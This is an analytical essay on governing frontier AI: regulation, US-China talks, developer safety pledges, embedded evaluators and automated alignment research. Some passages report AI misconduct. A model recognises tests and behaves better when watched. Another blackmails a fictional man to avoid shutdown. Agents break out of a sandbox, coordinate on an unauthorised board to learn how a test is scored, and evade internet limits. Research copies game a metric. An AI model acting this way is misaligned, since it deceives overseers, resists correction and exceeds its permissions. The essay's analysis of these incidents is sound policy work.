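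A larger difficulty is that nobody knows which row or column to worry about. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a system that can finish a year of programming may still be unable to run a company or escape its owner's control. Climate scientists, by contrast, can estimate the damage at 1.5 °C and at 2 °C before governments choose between those limits.

People who forecast AGI directly give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the forecasts don't directly contradict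 METR's trend. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

With this much uncertainty, each year of delay reduces the chance of acting in time, but no particular year looks like the last chance. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next twenty years, and governments need five years to build an effective authority. If they start now, they have a 75 per cent chance of finishing before AGI arrives, and each year they wait lowers that chance by five percentage points. With a carbon budget, a government can at least see when too few years remain.

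Starting early has a drawback, which Leech and colleagues describe as the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators who want to prevent harm from a new technology must write rules before they understand it, but if they wait until they understand it, people may already depend on it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, adds that even developers are immensely uncertain about future risks. One participant consulted for the report complained that after at least five years of discussion there was still no consensus on the right model of governance.

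Governments are already losing some options for controlling AI, which is a better argument for urgency than one that depends on when AGI will arrive. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Computing also becomes cheaper and more efficient, so the number of organisations able to train a model of a given ability keeps growing, as the number of nuclear powers did after 1949. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that no general regime over all AI is possible at present, because capabilities spread too quickly to small groups the state can barely observe. It recommends governing only the most advanced models.

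### Who can give orders

The EU has more legal authority over the most capable models than any other international body. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

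Most of the companies concerned are American or Chinese, and the Commission's power over them comes from their wish to sell in Europe. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission can therefore control what a company sells more easily than what it builds. Doker also criticises the Act for never mentioning AGI, and fears that countries that copy the Act, as Turkey has begun to do, will leave AGI out too.

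The American government has far more direct power, because most of the leading developers are in the United States, but it has chosen to use little of it for safety. No federal statute requires developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. California, however, has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and a similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI.

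The US government does use its authority when it wants to stay ahead of China. It restricts exports of advanced computer chips and allows some sales under licence, as VOA notes. A government that can decide which chips a Chinese company may buy could also set conditions for an American company that wants to use a hundred thousand. No single government could solve climate change, but one government could set rules for most of the leading AI developers, and two acting together could cover nearly all of them.

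In September 2026, those two governments agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement included a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

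Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that China's official news agency quoted Xi as telling Trump that AI must remain under human control. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement.

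A warning channel could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. Neither government has announced such a limit, or any way to inspect the other's developers.

The UN has even less power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts, who will summarise the evidence on AI each year without recommending policies, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can issue orders. The panel could still be useful if it gives governments an agreed account of the risks, as the IPCC did for climate change, but emissions are still rising decades after the IPCC's first report in 1990.

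### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect systems, require audits and limit how companies could use them. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea a month later. Supporters usually compare computer chips to uranium. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, developers need enormous numbers of them, and the data centres that house them are easy to see and use as much electricity as a city. An agency could register the chips, license the largest data centres and check what their owners were training.

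The comparison is weaker in what inspectors would count, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb barely changes, while the computing needed for a given capability falls quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* puts improvements in the efficiency of algorithms at around 400 per cent a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a fifth as many in a year and a twenty-fifth, or 4 × 10²⁴, in two years. That is below 10²⁵, the level above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. An agency would have to keep lowering its limit, and so inspect more and more organisations, or accept that it could watch only the newest models.

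Stealing plutonium also leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but a thief can copy a trained model without removing the original. An AI agency might therefore never discover a theft by counting, so it would need to be much better than the IAEA at preventing theft.

The most serious problem is political, because the five states whose weapons the IAEA cannot inspect include the United States and China, which also have the most advanced AI. An agency with the same structure could check that Brazil or Norway was not training a dangerous model without ever inspecting the leading developers. An agency worth having would inspect its strongest members first, which is closer to the plan that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on in 1946 than to the IAEA.

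Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared the record of central bodies in other fields and found that a strong one can influence governments well outside its own subject. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. A single body also saves money. Poorer countries and campaign groups can't afford to send people to every meeting when a dozen organisations discuss AI at once, and those organisations compete for the same few technical experts.

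Central bodies are slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent, but a later round with 125 parties took 91 months to agree on 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments do. At the recent rate, METR's time horizon would double twice in eight months and about twenty-three times in 91 months, though 91 months is much further than the trend can reliably be extrapolated.

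They also worry that the body could be a bad one. Companies can influence one institution more easily than twenty, though a rich company can send lobbyists to all twenty while its critics cannot. A treaty may also have to ask little of its members to attract many. The worst outcome, in their view, would be a weak agency that governments could point to whenever somebody proposed a better one. They recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill the gaps before deciding whether to centralise.

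That was reasonable advice in 2020. Six years later, the EU has filled part of the gap for models sold in Europe, but nobody has filled it for models that companies use internally or that armed forces develop. As a modest first step, the United States and China could agree to let inspectors check the largest training runs. Other countries could join later, and the two would not have to wait for 190 governments to agree on a definition of AI.

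*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) prefers Elinor Ostrom's approach, with many centres of authority instead of one. Her reasoning depended partly on local benefits, which some AI rules do bring. A city that stops its police from using a faulty face-recognition system protects its own residents whatever other cities do. But if a developer in another country loses control of a dangerous system, the city's rules won't help. Ostrom's approach therefore suits harms that stay where people use the technology, and a central authority suits those that spread.

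### Short-sighted, competitive or sincere?

Developers and governments may be moving too fast because they irrationally discount the future. They could also be moving too fast without irrational discounting, because they fear a rival or believe the benefits are worth the risk.

A sincere person can be in a hurry without being short-sighted. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of *T* years, waiting a year for safety work would lose one year of them, and a catastrophe would lose them all. Waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1/*T*. Someone who considers only the next 40 years should wait if this lowers the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points, while for someone who considers the next thousand years, anything above 0.1 points is enough. They disagree about how far ahead to look, but neither will change their mind when the time comes to wait.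 Smaller reductions would justify waiting for both of them if a catastrophe would take away more than the benefits of AI, such as people's lives.

Rivalry is a different explanation. In Gruetzemacher's table, governments develop military AI for strategic advantage, and he mentions long-term as well as short-term advantage, so they are hardly neglecting the future. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) explains the whole race as a failure of coordination. It argues that restraint will be harder to arrange for AI than it was for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, because AI has so many independent developers, including companies, universities, states and volunteers who share their code.

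The paper assumes that highly advanced AI without adequate safety measures would threaten everybody, including the winner of the race. If so, even the leader would prefer that everyone slow down, and Gruetzemacher was wrong to say that some would not gain from cooperation. But if the winner could control its system and use it to dominate the others, he was right, and the leader has a reason to refuse to cooperate. People who disagree about whether the winner could control its system will also disagree about whether a treaty is possible, even if they are all patient.

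Responses to a proposed binding agreement to slow down would show which of the three explanations applies. A rival would accept the agreement if the others were bound too. A sincere optimist would refuse, because slowing down would still mean losing the benefits. A short-sighted government would agree to rules that began in a few years, then ask for a delay when the start date approached.

The EU has come close to the last of these. It adopted the AI Act in 2024 and planned to apply most of its rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026. In July 2026, days before they were due to apply, a new law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported. The Commission had explained that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That is a good reason and may be the true one, but a government with time-inconsistent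 preferences would probably have given a similar one.

Most of the other evidence suggests both rivalry and optimism. In Shenzhen, Trump said he was proud that America led the world in superintelligence and called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". He doesn't sound like someone who plans to act later and keeps putting it off. A government with his views would need a reason to trust its rival, or evidence that the bad elements are worse than it thinks, before precommitment could help.

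The argument also depends less on future generations than it does for climate change. Most of the people who will suffer from today's emissions cannot vote yet, and many have not been born. If the shorter forecasts for AI are right, the people now making the decisions will live with the results, so even a politician who cares only about the next ten years should worry, unless she doubts the forecasts.

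### A few developers instead of everybody

The second feature fits AI better in Lazarus's version than in Levin and colleagues'. Gruetzemacher was right that customers help to pay for the next model, and hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots. But cancelling a subscription is easier than cutting carbon emissions, which can mean buying a different car or moving house. A few companies make the most important decisions about AI, including how capable the next models will be, how long to test them and whether to release them. These companies are best placed to reduce the danger, but each could lose customers, investors and its lead if it slowed down alone.

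Some of their leaders openly say the danger is real. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in an essay that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. He called on AI researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and asked how many more warnings Congress needed. She wants Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which would take the decision away from companies like Wang's.

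## AI developers as suppliers of AI safety

Sam Altman and Elon Musk already thought advanced AI was dangerous when they helped found OpenAI in December 2015. In May of that year, Altman had written to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing it, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In its founding announcement, OpenAI called for a leading research institution "which can prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

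In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it should build AI as well as warn about it because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. OpenAI has never publicly applied this promise to a rival.

In 2021 several senior OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic on much the same argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated it in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the danger of AI depends on how people build it, so a careful company at the frontier could "reduce the overall risk from AI" (Amodei, 2026). Other companies could copy its safety methods, and would want to if good practices attracted staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one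 of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

### When one more careful company adds to the danger

Critics reply that every new competitor makes the others hurry. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a 2013 model of such a race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team can skimp on safety to improve its chance of finishing first, and extra teams can increase the danger of a disaster.

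A simple calculation shows what the founding argument needs. Suppose a disaster has probability *r* if a careless company builds the most powerful AI first, and *c* if a careful one does. A careful company joins the race and has a chance *w* of winning it. The extra haste adds *a* to the risk whoever wins, but the newcomer's example leads the careless companies to improve, which takes *b* off theirs. Joining then lowers the total risk only if

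*a* < *w*(*r* − *c*) + (1 − *w*)*b*.

With *r* at 20 per cent, *c* at 10 per cent and *w* at one third, joining helps as long as the extra haste adds less than 3.3 percentage points of risk, assuming nobody copies the newcomer. If the others copy enough to cut their own risk by 2 points, the limit rises to 4.7 points.

But other people can use the same argument. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. The table starts with two careless companies and adds careful ones, on the assumptions that each newcomer adds 3 points of risk through haste, no company copies another, and all companies are equally likely to win.

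| Careful newcomers | Chance that a careful company wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 19.7% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 21% |
| 3 | 3/5 | 23% |

The first newcomer helps slightly, but two or three newcomers leave the world worse off than if nobody had joined. A founder who overestimates his chance of winning, or how careful he is, will join anyway.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic in it. The history offers some support to each side. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began. One company's restraint evidently achieved little. On the other hand, the companies that were supposed to make the race safer now set its pace. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI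 and Anthropic dominate progress at the frontier. Amodei also admits that the race to the top still works, though a little less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi takes this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to be at the front.

### Safety research that also sells

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human judgements. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip. OpenAI later used the same approach to make ChatGPT follow instructions and decline some harmful requests. The method contributed to safety, and it also turned language models into something that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

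Like the filter in the factory example, this kind of research reduces harm without reducing the activity. Developers have less reason to study remedies that would make their products less capable. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* recommends giving tools that leave people in charge priority over agents that act on their own, but the leading companies now sell such agents.

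Safety research also has to compete with products for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to a new "Superalignment" team, which would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue the work, which is some evidence that a rival with a better reputation for safety can attract staff.

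### Developers testing their own models

Developers know their models better than anyone else and test them heavily before release, but a model may recognise a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accused the evaluators of testing it or refused to answer in about 13 per cent of test conversations. It generally behaved unusually well after noticing. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, but it still did at least as well as earlier models.

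Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real situations, but recognises a share *q* of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of *m*(1 − *q*). For a model that misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations, the measured rate will be 5 per cent if it recognises half the tests, and 1 per cent if it recognises nine in ten. A lower measured rate may therefore mean that a model is safer or that it is better at recognising tests.

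Tests can exaggerate danger too. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers got a model to blackmail a fictional man who planned to shut it down, after repeatedly closing off its other options. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Britain's AI Security Institute complained that July that many such tests relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. The researchers replied that they had meant to show what a model could do under pressure, not what it usually does.

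Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in developers' conclusions as well as in their tests. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. Anthropic revised the report during METR's review (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI that automates AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people have a poor record of judging how much AI helps them.

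To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish that verdict. But a developer decides what goes into such a report. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Promises to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing models with particular dangerous abilities. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted their own versions within a year. These policies were the kind of precommitment Lazarus wanted from Congress, except that each company could rewrite its own policy.

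In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". Under its new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI had already written in 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

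If two companies are level and each will pause only with a significant lead, neither will pause. The conditional promise therefore has no effect in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to hurry. Kaplan's explanation fits a company that fears its rivals better than one that lacks resolve, and a company that fears its rivals should welcome a rule that binds everyone. A critic could reply that Anthropic knew about its rivals when it made the original promise in 2023.

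OpenAI's conduct later in the year is better evidence for self-regulation. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face". In September it paused more training after an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access. Days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

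Shelving a flagship product is expensive, and no law required OpenAI to do it. But its earlier pauses followed incidents that had embarrassed the company or were about to, much as American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations only after the Three Mile Island accident. OpenAI also decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and no outsider has the authority to overrule it.

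### What outside investigators added

The worst of those incidents happened in July. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and the agents broke out of the environment that was supposed to isolate them and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported. Nobody was hurt in these cases.

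OpenAI invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate the July attack. In August the two nonprofits reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. This was more alarming than a single program's malfunction, because safeguards that monitor one agent at a time may miss what a group is doing.

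The investigators nearly missed some of it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted confidential information from their report and suggested changes to its structure and tone, some of which the investigators made. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement in drafting and redacting the report.

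An air-accident investigator does not have to worry about being invited back. The Chicago scientists could at least submit their warning, the Franck Report, unedited, though the government then kept it secret.

### The case for a slower race

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he thought that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

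He had opposed earlier calls for a pause because he did not know what anyone would do with the extra time. He wrote that studying the safety of 2023's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He believed that another year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

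His plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It could not take the second alone, and even if its rivals were willing, it would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law.

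Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but had a different idea of pacing. He thought research was unlikely to slow down but companies could hold back what they had developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from its misuse but doesn't address Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

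President Trump rejected the proposal, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. That criticism was easy to make because Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, and a slowdown combined with those controls would leave Chinese companies further behind.

Others suspected a commercial motive. A warning that a product may become powerful enough to take over the internet also advertises its power. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and Alberto mentions readers who took the essay for marketing. Quartz had described an earlier Amodei essay on the dangers of AI as partly a "positioning statement".

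Marketing is not a complete explanation, because most companies would rather not tell investors before a stock market listing that they intend to develop their main product more slowly. A slower race could still help the leaders by making it harder for anybody to catch up, so the bootlegger test is whether Anthropic would accept limits that gave it no advantage over its rivals. Amodei's first step meets this test only weakly, because admitting a few evaluators is only a small burden on the company. A much better test would be a limit on computing power that applied to the leaders but not to companies far behind.

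Zvi objects from the opposite side. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. If he thinks even a universal pause is undesirable, he disagrees with his critics about how likely safe AI is, and diplomacy would not settle that disagreement.

### Laws that developers propose and oppose

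Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law with five elements:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
3. They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits would prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely.
5. Government and industry would control the overall pace of the frontier.

He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed every rule. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he writes. Few industries have asked for this much regulation. Zvi agrees with most of it but expects companies to meet the first two requirements only on paper. His example is Anthropic itself, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's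 law and keeps another for its own decisions.

Developers have taken different positions on bills that were close to passing. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans and annual audits, arguing that the federal government should regulate instead. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed a milder bill without compulsory audits, which became law. In April 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to protect developers from liability for some catastrophes, including those that killed 100 or more people, if they had published safety reports and not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed that bill. It would have lowered the share of harm that a developer bears if the developer published a report, which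 is the reverse of what the factory example recommends.

The industry also funds both sides of the election campaign. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, have put more than 100 million dollars into a political fund that opposes strict state laws. Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to a group that supports regulation. Voters who want stricter rules therefore have one developer as an ally against others, but they also depend on its money to make their case.

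### Measuring the industry's influence

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for a 2024 study of regulatory capture. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned the companies' control of information. Seven mentioned the companies' prestige, and seven mentioned their influence over the media. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak rules or none, or to rules that overemphasized some goals and neglected others.

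The study describes well how companies might exert influence, but it cannot show how much influence they have. It records what 17 people believe, and by Carpenter and Moss's standard such beliefs prove nothing about any particular law.

A presidential order of June 2026 comes closer to meeting that standard. A draft would have given the government up to 90 days to examine the most advanced models before release. President Trump put off signing it after objections from industry figures, including the investor David Sacks, and the version he signed allowed 30 days (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final order, according to Fortune (2026). The rule changed in the direction its industry opponents had asked for, but proving capture would also require showing that the public interest required 90 days and that the leading developers, rather than investors, had brought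 about the change. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, explains that companies do not have to submit models for testing at all, and that the White House went through the details with four of them in August.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. About 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates in the United States went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Universities cannot afford to train the largest models, so academics who want to study them often need a company's permission, money or computers, which gives companies influence over research.

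In 2025, Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published since January 2020. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing. They paid less attention than before to problems that appear once people use the model, including bias, and the researchers found large gaps on medicine, finance, addictive features and copyright. A company might neglect those subjects because they threaten its revenue, or because it honestly considers them less important than loss of control, and the figures are consistent with both explanations. Either way, a government that relied on company research would know much more about some harms than others.

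### Using AI to make AI safe

If AI speeds up the development of AI, it may also speed up safety research, and several developers plan to rely on this. Anthropic described an early experiment in April 2026. It concerned a problem that people will face if AI becomes much more capable than they are: can a weak supervisor train a strong student without holding it back? A small model stands in for the people and a larger one for the advanced AI. Researchers measure success by the share of the gap that training closes,

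(*P* − *P*_weak) / (*P*_strong − *P*_weak),

where *P* is the strong model's performance after the weak one has supervised it, *P*_weak is the weak model's own performance, and *P*_strong is what the strong model could achieve with perfect supervision. If the three figures are 75, 60 and 80, the training has closed three-quarters of the gap.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days, sharing their findings, and closed 97 per cent for about 18,000 dollars. Their best method closed 94 per cent of the gap on new mathematical problems, but only 47 per cent on programming. When Anthropic tried the method on a full-sized commercial model, it made no statistically significant difference. Some copies had also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One copy found that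 the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer.

The agents had an unusually favourable problem, with a single score that a computer could calculate. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues made a broader claim in their August paper, "Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures". Reliability is a demanding standard because an alignment failure, such as flattering users or hiding mistakes, may have no agreed score, and a remedy has to work on examples the automated researcher never saw without damaging the model's other behaviour.

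Speed makes checking more important because an automated researcher can try many ideas. If it tests 100 useless remedies and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4 per cent. If somebody else then runs a second, independent test with the same 5 per cent chance of a lucky pass, the chance that at least one useless remedy passes both falls to about 22 per cent. The second test helps only if the automated researcher cannot see or influence it. Registration addressed the same problem of lucky passes in drug trials.

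At present the developers do most of this checking, often with their own models. Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators then worked at the company to judge how far AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

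### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Placing a METR team inside Anthropic is the furthest anyone has gone in separating the people who build the most advanced AI from those who judge it. Since October, six METR employees have had desks, company computers and access to internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic is not allowed to veto their findings. It may require certain narrow kinds of redaction, and METR may say publicly if it considers a redaction excessive.

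*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR meets this condition better than most because it accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models (METR, *Featured Research*). It has also separated its six evaluators at Anthropic from its other staff, so that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on different projects cannot see the evaluators' material (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

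Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, three weeks after Amodei promised evaluators freedom from "editorial control". Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and its position seems to have softened within days. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter demanding independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

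Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A bank examiner also works for an authority that can order the bank to stop. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could say so publicly, but Anthropic could still release the model.

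An embedded team depends on the company's continued goodwill in another way. Any of the developers that METR reviewed together in early 2026 could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In his response to Amodei's second essay, Zvi wrote that the promise of employee-like access had not fully held up in practice, mainly because the companies have so much intellectual property to protect.

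Companies could also inspect one another, as nuclear operators do. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes a later attempt at a similar arrangement. Rivals have the expertise and no wish to flatter each other. But developers most want to hide their methods from rivals, and competition may tempt rivals to find fault.

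### Who pays, who chooses and who can stop a release

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this endorsement of "self-policing" with the mounting calls for regulation.

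The accord extends outside evaluation to companies that had shown less interest in it. However, it names no public auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an evaluator that suits it. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

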